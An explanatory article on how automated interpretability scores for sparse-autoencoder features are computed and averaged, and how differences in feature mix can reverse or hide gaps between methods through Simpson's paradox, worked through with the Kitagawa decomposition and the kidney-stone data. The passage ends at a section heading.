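# Comparing interpretability scores when some kinds of feature are harder to explain than others

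## How explanations of model features are scored and averaged

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in words what the internal parts of another model respond to, and a test scores each description by how well it predicts what its part does. Researchers average these scores over a few hundred or a thousand parts to get an aggregate score. They use it to compare new methods of writing descriptions, or of dividing a model into parts, with older ones. Some parts are much easier to describe than others, so the aggregate score depends on the choice of parts as well as the quality of the method.

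### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers call these parts features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model whose activity people take to stand for something in the input or output, such as feminine pronouns or the names of football positions. Single neurons were the first candidates, but most of them turned out to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate these things. It rewrites the activity of one layer as a few active features out of a very large set, called its dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the standard form, where $\phi$ is the layer's activity at one token (a word or piece of a word):

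$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(\phi - b_d) + b_{e,i}\big), \qquad \hat\phi = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

The number $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat\phi$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $w_i$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned parameters. Training brings $\hat\phi$ close to $\phi$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Architectures differ mainly in how they enforce this sparsity. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest activities and sets the rest to zero.

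The dictionaries that Zhang and Wang tested hold between about 4,000 and 131,000 features, and Anthropic has trained one with 34 million. Nobody can read through that many by hand. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools, estimated in a July 2024 blog post that explaining 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 using an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier automatic methods.

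### From activity to explanation

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the explain-and-score procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first posted in 2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to autoencoder features, added scores that take less compute, and released the code as a library called delphi.

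A feature that Paulo and colleagues describe illustrates the three steps of their pipeline. It is active on the word "buffer" and some related words.

1. They run the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where the feature is active, and how strongly.
2. They pick 40 of the activating passages, each 32 tokens long, put markers around the active tokens and list the strengths after each passage. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages and writes a short explanation.
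3. They give the explanation to a second language model, the scorer, along with other passages. The scorer has to work out from the explanation alone where the feature is active.

The choice of passages in the second step can change the score considerably, and the better choice depends on the feature. For one feature, an explanation based only on the passages with the strongest activity described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. An explanation based on passages from the whole range of activity also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow explanation scored 0.74 on detection, one of the tests defined below, and the wider one scored 0.93. For another feature, which concerns food and leftovers, the strongest passages led to an explanation that scored 0.89. The wider sample made the pattern harder for the explainer to identify,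 and the resulting explanation scored 0.54.

### Four scores

Four scores are in common use, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared all four in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

| Score | What the scorer does | Range | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Decides which passages activate the feature | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
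| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept | 0 to 1 | About the share of passages that express it |

**Simulation** is the original score of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts the feature's activity on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activity over all tokens of all test passages together. If $a_t$ is the true activity on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ the prediction, with bars for averages, then

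$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Correlation depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so predictions that are all exactly half the true values still score 1. The usual test set mixes five passages of very strong activity with five random ones, which keeps the cost down but biases the score towards strong activity. EleutherAI points to a second bias, towards explanations that are too broad. If a feature is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't", an explanation that just names "stop" is too broad, but a scorer who relies on it can still reach a high correlation.

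**Detection** turns the explanation into a yes-or-no classifier. The scorer sees whole passages without markers and says which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues give their scorer a practice exercise that will do to work a score by hand. The explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and there are five snippets:

- a Patriots tight end (activating)
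- the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* (not activating)
- a defensive end at a media day (not activating)
- videos that cannot carry advertising (not activating)
- tackles and a guard on an offensive line (activating)

Suppose a scorer says yes to the first, third and fifth. It has found both activating snippets, a rate of 2/2, and has correctly rejected two of the other three, a rate of 2/3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

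$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.83$$

A scorer that labels every passage as activating gets a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, which is chance level. Its plain accuracy would be 71% in EleutherAI's tests, which used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages for each feature.

Van der Ben and colleagues instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an activating passage gets a higher rating than a non-activating one, with ties counting half. In the example, the activating passage gets the higher rating in four of the six possible pairs and ties in the other two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83 again. The two measures always agree for yes-or-no answers, so readers can compare their scores directly.

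**Fuzzing** applies the same test to individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they match the explanation. Pipelines differ in how they make the wrong examples. EleutherAI's version used 70 activating passages per feature and marked the wrong tokens in 20 of them. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and their scores, instead marks tokens in passages where the feature is not active.

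Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The non-activating passages carry more marks than the activating ones. A rule that ignores the explanation and only counts marks, given the number a non-activating passage carries, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Guessing without looking at the passages still gives 0.5, but a scorer could in principle do far better than that with a useless explanation. Chen does not find that this has changed any published ranking, so the result is a reason to distrust the level of a fuzzing score more than the order of two scores.

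**Purity** comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and runs in the other direction. The scorer rates passages of ordinary text as expressing the concept in the explanation clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers discard the partial cases. They then rank the remaining passages by the feature's activity and ask whether the passages that express the concept come first. The score is average precision,

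$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of concept passages among the top $j$, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages found by that point. Take five passages in order of activity, of which the first, second and fourth express the concept. Precision at those three places is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. A low value means that the feature is also strongly active on unrelated text. Puri and colleagues found one feature that reacts to the word "each" and to many other general words, and its purity suffers accordingly. Purity has no fixed chance level. In a large test set, a feature that has nothing to do with the concept scores about the share of passages that express it, so two purity figures are comparable only if the test sets are similar in this respect.

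The four scores measure overlapping but different things. Over 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scores 0.90 on fuzzing because it picks out the right kind of token, but 0.43 on detection because it is too vague about the surrounding text. Another, about web links with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator has to guess which part of the link is active.

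Scores with the same name can also come from different tests. For example, Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation by token, but the prompt they print is for producing one number per text.

These methods were still standard in late 2026. Neuronpedia runs a version of delphi's predecessor. SAEBench, a public benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, uses detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench collects 29 windows of 21 tokens for each feature, shows 15 to the explainer and keeps 14 for the test. Researchers moved away from simulation mainly because of its cost. Paulo and colleagues put detection at $588 per 100,000 features with an open 70-billion-parameter model, and the cheapest form of simulation at $3,600. The explainers and scorers also tend to be small, cheap models. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini,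 both well below frontier models in capability.

One newer alternative is intruder detection, in which a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to a protein model, using four activating windows and one intruder, so chance accuracy is 0.20.

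### From feature scores to one number

Zhang and Wang surveyed how published work gets from feature scores to a score for a method. The norm is to draw features at random and take the plain mean,

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

so that every sampled feature counts the same, whatever its kind and however much it contributes to the model. Practice around that norm varies more than the formula suggests.

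| Work | Features scored | Condition for inclusion | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Over 500 | 100 activating test passages each | Median and interquartile range |
| SAEBench | 1,000 per dictionary | Not dead (active at least sometimes) | Mean |
| Puri and colleagues | 1,000 from one layer | Random choice | Full distributions, sometimes means |
| van der Ben and colleagues | About 250 | Peak activity above a threshold | Mean and standardised difference |
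| Zhang and Wang | 80 per dictionary | Active in at least 80 passages | Mean for each quarter of the features, ranked by share of total activity |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 141 of 150 sampled | Middling frequency, then a density screen | Mean accuracy per feature, with 0.5 as the bar for "interpretable" |

Zhang and Wang's survey may describe SAEBench incorrectly. They say SAEBench reports a median and interquartile range, but that wording matches the tables of Paulo and colleagues, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes a mean. They also say SAEBench chooses features by how strongly they relate to certain classification tasks, whereas *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a random choice. Anyone who wants to reproduce a SAEBench figure should check the code.

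The choice of summary determines how much each feature affects the result. A mean depends on every feature's score, including the scores of the few features that nobody can explain. A median doesn't change with how low the worst scores are. A share above a threshold counts only whether each feature reaches it. For example, Bills and colleagues found that roughly 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. EleutherAI also plots a pooled curve, which combines the test passages of all features and shows accuracy by strength of activity. The curve shows the levels of activity at which explanations fail, usually weak ones, but not which features they fail on. Zhang and Wang propose a mean that weights each feature by its average share of the total activity.

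Filters have at least as much influence, but reports mention them less prominently. A feature that is never active in the test text cannot be scored, but any stricter cut-off is a choice. Van der Ben and colleagues had 264 features of the model Apertus-8B with at least one activating passage, but only 130 with at least ten. EleutherAI suggests excluding features that respond to a few specific tokens regardless of context, because a simple rule can already identify them. These features make up a substantial portion of the dictionary in the early layers of GPT-2. Excluding them saves money but also removes a whole kind of feature from the average.

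The spread in scores between features is large compared with the differences researchers want to detect. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76, with the middle half of the features scoring between 0.67 and 0.86. Leaving the activity strengths out of the explainer's prompt lowered the median to 0.75. Random explanations had a median of 0.51, so the useful part of the scale is fairly short. Because the upper and lower quartiles are 0.19 apart and the methods differ by only 0.01, a modest change in which features are sampled can move the aggregate score as much as the change in method does.

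### Two kinds of comparison

Whether that can happen depends on what the researchers are comparing. If they compare explainers, they can use a shared feature set: every explainer describes the same features of the same dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues did this with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Both received the same ten passages for each feature, and one fixed scorer judged the results. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two scores of feature $i$. The difference between the two averages is then the average of the differences,

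$$\bar a - \bar b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)$$

When two methods are scored on the same features, a feature that is hard to explain with either method lowers both scores, and to the extent that it lowers them equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them. That difference can still depend on which features are sampled. The buffer feature favours one way of choosing passages and the food feature favours the other, so a sample with many features like the buffer feature could rank the methods differently from a sample with many like the food feature.

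A comparison can accidentally average scores over different sets of features. EleutherAI compared several models as explainers on 350 features and added a human explainer, who covered only 35. The human average is comparable with the others only if those 35 are typical. Using only the features that can be scored in every condition avoids this problem. When van der Ben and colleagues tested features of the model Pythia-160M on four collections of text, they used the 190 that were active in all four, out of 258 that were active in at least one.

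Comparing dictionaries is harder. Each autoencoder learns its own features, so there is no feature $i$ that appears in both and nothing to subtract. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the samples from dictionaries A and B, with $N_A$ and $N_B$ features, all that the researchers have is

$$\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i\in F_A} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{j\in F_B} b_j$$

which mixes two things: how well each dictionary's features lend themselves to explanation, kind for kind, and which kinds of feature each dictionary contains. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three autoencoder architectures on Pythia-160M in this way and note that the features "are not matched across architectures". The largest gap they found, between the Matryoshka and Standard architectures, was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation in favour of Standard. The same pair differed by 0.01 on fuzzing. Nothing in those figures tells a reader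 how much of the simulation gap would survive if both dictionaries had the same kinds of feature in the same proportions.

Paulo and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries score higher is a comparison of this second sort, and the filters can affect it. In their autoencoder with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with around 10% in the version with 16,000 features. A cut-off at 200 activations would therefore remove about three times as large a share of the larger dictionary before scoring.

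## How the mix of features can reverse or hide a difference between methods

Suppose that researchers compare two methods of training sparse autoencoders, A and B. They draw 100 features from each dictionary, score an explanation for every feature, and sort the features into two categories. Single-token features are active on one particular token whatever surrounds it. Contextual features depend on the wider text and are harder to explain. This example uses invented numbers:

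| Category | A: features | A: mean score | B: features | B: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | 20 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Contextual | 80 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.84 |

A is ahead by 0.05 on single-token features and by 0.10 on contextual ones, but B is ahead by 0.09 in the aggregate. Statisticians call this a reversal, or Simpson's paradox. It comes from the weights. An aggregate score is an average of the category scores, weighted by the feature mix, and the two dictionaries have different mixes:

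$$0.2\cdot 0.95+0.8\cdot 0.70=0.75, \qquad 0.8\cdot 0.90+0.2\cdot 0.60=0.84$$

If A and B swapped mixes and kept their category scores, A would lead by 0.90 to 0.66. If both dictionaries were half single-token and half contextual, A would lead by 0.825 to 0.75. So with the same category scores, A's aggregate score minus B's could be −0.09, +0.075 or +0.24, depending on the mixes.

### Splitting the gap

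In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two influences. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age distributions, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain. Write $p_k$ for the share of category $k$ in a method's sample and $s_k$ for the mean score in that category. Kitagawa's decomposition is then

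$$\bar s_A-\bar s_B=\underbrace{\sum_k (p_k^A-p_k^B)\,\frac{s_k^A+s_k^B}{2}}_{\text{mix part}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{p_k^A+p_k^B}{2}\,(s_k^A-s_k^B)}_{\text{quality part}}$$

The formula is exact: multiplying out the brackets makes the cross terms cancel and leaves $p_k^A s_k^A - p_k^B s_k^B$ for each category. For the invented example, the mix part is

$$(0.2-0.8)\cdot 0.925+(0.8-0.2)\cdot 0.65=-0.555+0.390=-0.165$$

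and the quality part is

$$0.5\cdot 0.05+0.5\cdot 0.10=+0.075$$

which add up to −0.09. The mix part is the gap that would appear if the dictionaries differed only in their mixes and had the same score in each category. The quality part is the gap that would appear if they had the same mix and differed only in their scores.

Kitagawa wrote about rates, such as deaths per thousand, but the method also works for mean scores because the algebra doesn't require $s_k$ to be a rate. Oaxaca and Sierminska warn against assuming that the original method carries over to other data. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* states the general rule that the formula works whenever a total is the product of two quantities, one of which is generally a composition. Each feature must belong to exactly one category.

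A reader can also apply the formula without individual feature scores if a published table gives the category shares and category means.

The formula could use other weights instead of averages. With A's mix as the weights, the quality part is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09. With B's mix it is 0.06, and Kitagawa's version is halfway between. (Using one set of weights for both methods is called direct standardisation, which statisticians also use to compare hospitals.) Kitagawa also offered a three-part version that reports the interaction separately. With B as the baseline, the parts are −0.18 for the mix, +0.06 for quality and +0.03 for the interaction, which is positive because A has more features in the category where its lead is larger. For A and B, the choice of weights affects only the size of the quality part, but it could affect the sign if each method led in one category.

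Reporting the parts as percentages of the gap stops making sense when they have opposite signs. In the example, the mix would account for 183% of B's lead and quality for −83%. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, reports that mortality there fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births. Changes within birthweight bands lowered it by 8.01, and a worse distribution of birthweights raised it by 0.45. An earlier version ignored the signs and attributed about 95% of the improvement to the changes within bands. The current version withdraws that figure and reports the two amounts instead.

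### When the mix outweighs the quality

With two categories, the decomposition gives an exact condition for a reversal. Let $p$ be the share of easy features, so that $1-p$ is the share of hard ones, and let $e$ and $h$ mark scores on easy and hard features. If one method has a larger share of easy features, it has a smaller share of hard ones by the same amount, and the mix part simplifies to

$$(p^A-p^B)\,D, \qquad D=\frac{s_e^A+s_e^B}{2}-\frac{s_h^A+s_h^B}{2}$$

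Here $D$ is the difficulty gap: how much higher easy features score than hard ones, averaged over the two methods. Call the quality part $Q$. If A leads in both categories, $Q$ is positive, and B comes out ahead in the aggregate exactly when

$$(p^B-p^A)\,D > Q$$

A reversal happens when the difference in mix times the difficulty gap exceeds the quality gap. Here, 0.6 × 0.275 = 0.165, more than twice the quality gap of 0.075. The methods would tie at a mix difference of 0.075/0.275, or about 27 percentage points, for example if 36% of A's features and 64% of B's were single-token.

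A smaller difference in mix still distorts the result. If 40% of A's features and 60% of B's were single-token, A would score 0.80 and B 0.78. The ranking would be right, but A's lead would be 0.02 instead of 0.075, and a reader might well dismiss it as noise. I expect differences in mix to hide a lead much more often than they reverse it, since every such difference causes some distortion when difficulty varies.

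A small aggregate lead can come from the mix alone. The epidemiologist Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out the general point in 1959, when others suggested that a third factor might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Nickerson and Brown (2019) restate it as a product in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*. If two methods are equally good within each category, the aggregate gap equals the mix difference times the difficulty gap. The mix difference cannot exceed 1, so the mix alone can produce a lead only if the difficulty gap is at least as large as that lead.

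That requirement is hard to meet for a large lead but easy to meet for the leads of 0.01 or 0.02 that are common in this field. With the difficulty gap of 0.275 from the example, a mix difference of less than four percentage points produces a lead of 0.01. Sampling alone can produce a difference that large. If half of a dictionary's features are single-token, the shares of single-token features in two random samples of 250 will differ by at least that much about two times in five.

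Some scores rule out a reversal whatever the mixes. A method's average always lies between its lowest and highest category scores, so A cannot fall behind B if A's worst category score is above B's best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds that if the ranges overlap, some pair of mixes will produce a reversal. In the example, A's scores run from 0.70 to 0.95 and B's from 0.60 to 0.90, so a reversal is possible. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, prove that with two categories, a reversal also requires each method's scores to differ between the categories and the category sizes to differ between the methods.

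The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which at most 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That figure is a poor guide to how often reversals occur with feature dictionaries, because their mixes of features and the difficulty of explaining them are not random draws. It also leaves out cases where the mix shrinks one method's lead without reversing it.

### The kidney-stone data

The best-known real example comes from a comparison of treatments for kidney stones. C. R. Charig and colleagues reported the results in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986). They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes stones through a small puncture in the back, had the higher success rate overall. Nickerson and Brown give the counts by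 stone size, which they took from the original tables:

| Stones | Open surgery | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than percutaneous surgery on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Three quarters of the open operations were on large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with under a quarter of the percutaneous ones. Kitagawa's decomposition splits the overall gap of −4.57 percentage points into a mix part of −9.94 and a treatment part of +5.37. The size of the mix part is the difference in the share of large stones (about 52 points) multiplied by the difficulty gap (about 19 points). It is well above the size of the treatment part, so the reversal condition holds comfortably.

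Nickerson and Brown measure the difficulty gap slightly differently, by pooling the patients of both treatments, and get 16 points. They say that a reversal follows because 16 is greater than the overall gap of 5, but that comparison shows only that a reversal is possible. To establish a reversal, a test must also account for the mix difference, as their second test does. It uses correlations and amounts to checking that 0.16 × 0.52, or about 0.08, is greater than 0.05.

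Reversals can involve more than two categories. Nickerson and Brown mention that Alaska Airlines had a higher share of on-time flights than America West in each of five cities but a lower share overall.

The statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described the phenomenon earlier, in 1899 and 1903. The case where an association exists in the aggregate but in none of the groups is now named after Yule. For example, if two methods both scored 0.90 on single-token features and 0.60 on contextual ones, but had A's and B's mixes of features, their aggregate scores would be 0.66 and 0.84.

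Edward Simpson's 1951 paper gives an example in which combining two groups hides a difference without reversing it. In his invented table of 52 patients, half of the treated and half of the untreated survive. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients and 4 of 7 untreated patients survive, and among women, 12 of 27 and 2 of 5 do, so treatment looks better for both. Simpson also used the same numbers for a pack of playing cards, where the combined figures are the sensible ones to use, so the arithmetic alone does not determine whether to combine the groups. Colin Blyth named Simpson's paradox in 1972.

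### What a shared feature set rules out

On a shared feature set, both explainers have the same mix, so the mix part is zero and the gap between the means is

$$\bar a-\bar b=\sum_k p_k\,(a_k-b_k)$$

If two explainers are scored on the same features and no scores are missing, an explainer that leads in every category also has the higher overall mean. The difference between the overall means is the sum of the differences within each category, weighted by the category's share of the features, so it is positive when all of those differences are positive.

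Comparing methods on a shared feature set can still hide a category in which the overall loser does better. Suppose two more invented explainers, C and D, are scored on the same 80 single-token and 20 contextual features. C scores 0.92 on the single-token features and 0.60 on the contextual ones, while D scores 0.90 and 0.65. C wins the aggregate by 0.856 to 0.850, although D scores 0.05 higher on contextual features. With 50 features of each kind, D would win by 0.775 to 0.760. C wins only when single-token features make up more than 0.05/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 71%, of the set. A shared feature set makes the comparison fair for that set, but the choice of set also determines how much weight each kind of feature gets in the aggregate.

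Missing scores remove the guarantee. Give two explainers the category scores of A and B from the first example, and a shared set of 50 features of each kind. With complete data, A leads by 0.825 to 0.75. Now suppose that B's explainer returns nothing usable for 40 of the contextual features, the researchers leave those out of B's average, and the other ten still average 0.60. B's mean becomes

$$\frac{50\cdot 0.90+10\cdot 0.60}{60}=0.85$$

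and B takes the lead by failing on hard features. Dropping the 40 features for both explainers would restore A's lead, at the cost of making contextual features a small part of the comparison.

### Medians and pooled measures

The guarantee also depends on the use of a mean. Paulo and colleagues report medians, and a median can reverse even on a complete shared set. Six invented features are enough to show it:

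| Feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Single-token 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Single-token 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Contextual 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Contextual 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Contextual 3 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

A has the higher median for single-token features (0.95 against 0.85) and for contextual ones (0.60 against 0.50), but B has the higher median over all six features (0.75 against 0.66). The overall median is halfway between the two middle scores, which here are the worst single-token score and the best contextual one (0.70 and 0.62 for A, 0.80 and 0.70 for B). B is better on exactly those two features. A's overall mean is higher, 0.73 against 0.68, as it must be when A's mean is higher in both categories.

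The guarantee for means also covers the share of features above a threshold, because that share is a mean of zeros and ones. The median of the feature-by-feature differences cannot reverse either, because if it is positive in every category, at least half of all the differences are positive.

Pooled measures are calculated from the scorer's answers for all features together. One is precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. Suppose the scorer reads the same passages with each method's explanations. With A's, it says yes to 20 passages for single-token features, 19 of them correctly, and to 80 for contextual features, 56 of them correctly. With B's, it says yes to 80 and 20 passages, 72 and 12 of them correctly. A's precision is higher in both categories (0.95 against 0.90 and 0.70 against 0.60), but its pooled precision is lower (0.75 against 0.84). The numbers are the same as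 in the first example, but here both methods explain the same features. The order reverses because pooled precision weights each category by its number of "yes" answers, which differs between the methods. Accuracy and recall (the share of activating passages that the scorer finds) don't have this problem on a shared test set, because the passages fix their denominators.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, studied a close relative of this effect in language models. A pooled measure is a ratio of sums, and the averaged version is a mean of ratios:

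$$\frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i B_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{A_i}{B_i}$$

For accuracy, every $B_i$ is 1 and the two are equal. For precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the translation score BLEU, they generally differ, sometimes drastically. Yuan and colleagues prove that averaging an almost unsmoothed F1-type score over single examples gives very nearly the accuracy, which is a different measure.

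They then checked how often the pooled and averaged scores disagree about which of two models is better, comparing successive stages of a model in training. The two scores moved in opposite directions in 59 of 115 steps on one paraphrase task, 46 of 100 on a second, and 77 of 195 on translation. Successive stages of training are nearly equally good, so disagreement in about half of the steps is roughly what chance would produce. The result is a reason for caution in close comparisons, but it is weaker evidence about methods that are far apart. Close comparisons are common in interpretability, so a report that gives a pooled score should state that the score is pooled.

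Odds ratios have a milder defect, which is that the overall ratio can be lower than the ratio in every category even when both methods have the same mix of features. Suppose one method gets 90% of easy features and 20% of hard ones above a threshold, and another gets 80% and 10%. The odds ratio is 2.25 in each category. If half of each method's features are easy and half are hard, the overall shares are 55% and 45%, and the odds ratio is 1.49. This still favors the first method, but by less than in either category.

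### Averages over inputs

Averaging over inputs can hide differences within a single feature in the same way. Researchers often test a claim about what a feature does by switching the feature off and measuring the average change in the model's output. If the feature matters for half of the inputs and does nothing for the other half, the average change is still positive, so the claim appears to hold for the whole dataset.

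*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes a case from its author's own work. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The names come in one of two orders, ABBA or BABA, where A is the answer and B is the repeated name. An autoencoder feature seemed important for the task when the researchers averaged over all prompts, but its activity showed that it was involved only in the BABA prompts.

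The post's second case is about steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly as the steering became stronger, but the answers to a sizeable fraction of the questions moved the wrong way. The post's two anecdotes show that the problem occurs, but not how often. The author recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. Readers could see from a large variance that the effect is uneven, but not which inputs are responsible, and the author warns that trying one split after another until something explains the variance starts to look like p-hacking.

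## Evidence that feature types differ in difficulty and that methods differ in their mix

Feature mix can distort a comparison only if some categories are harder to explain than others and the compared sets contain those categories in different proportions. There is good evidence for both conditions, but few studies measure them together.

### Trained and randomised models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, come closest. They wanted to know whether explanation scores can distinguish a model that has learned something from one that hasn't. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

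- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", before any training
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output) left in place
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input vector, so that a word has a different vector each time it occurs

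Most of the autoencoders were TopK, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write the explanations and score them, mainly by fuzzing.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control stays near chance. In the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on one-layer models, where scores differed clearly between trained and random models. The similarity has therefore been shown only for larger models in the Pythia family.

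A modest gap between trained and randomised models could also go unnoticed in samples of 100 features, so "similar" is only approximate. If scores vary between features as much as they did for Paulo and colleagues, the difference between two means of 100 features has a margin of error of about ±0.04. Individual scores are noisy too. Van der Ben and colleagues found a feature whose simulation score ranged from −0.316 to 0.707 over five draws of passages.

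### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the randomised models to have simpler features, and they measured simplicity by token entropy. Take the passages that activate a feature most strongly, the same ones that the explainer reads, and add up the feature's activity on each distinct token. If $A_v$ is the total for token $v$, then

$$p_v=\frac{A_v}{\sum_u A_u}, \qquad H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

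A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. A feature with half its activity on one token and a quarter on each of two others has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and one with its activity spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rises as the activity is spread over more tokens and as it is spread more evenly.

The randomised models tended to have lower entropy than the trained ones, meaning that more of their features respond to only one or a few tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, whereas features in the randomised models did not become more complex with depth. The control had high entropy throughout, as expected, because its tokens have no consistent vectors for a feature to respond to.

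An appendix plots the entropy of each feature against its fuzzing score for several layers of Pythia-6.9B. In the randomised versions, features with higher entropy generally have lower scores. The trend is weaker in the trained model because some of its features have high entropy but still score well. One plausible example is a feature that is active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development, which the explainer described correctly. The control's features have high entropy and low scores, with no visible correlation between the two. Pooling all the versions into a single plot would therefore overstate how much entropy lowers scores, because the control's features are unexplainable for a different reason.

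In these results, the trained and randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B have similar average scores but different mixes of features. Kitagawa's decomposition splits the gap between their averages (trained minus randomised) into a part due to mix and a part due to quality. If high-entropy features are harder to explain, the trained model's mix lowers its average, so the mix part is negative. Since the overall gap is close to zero, the quality part must be positive by about the same amount. The trained model would then score higher than the randomised one if both had the same mix of features.

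That is an inference from plots. Heap and colleagues don't give the mean score or the share of features in each range of entropy, so a reader cannot calculate the two parts. It is also not a reversal, because the randomised models did not score clearly higher, and nobody has shown that the trained model scores higher in every range of entropy.

Token entropy is a rough measure of difficulty. A feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context. Single-token features are also not always easy for the explainer. In one randomised model, a feature is active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". The passages share only this fragment of spelling, but the explanation, "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", doesn't mention it.

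### Features that do the most damage

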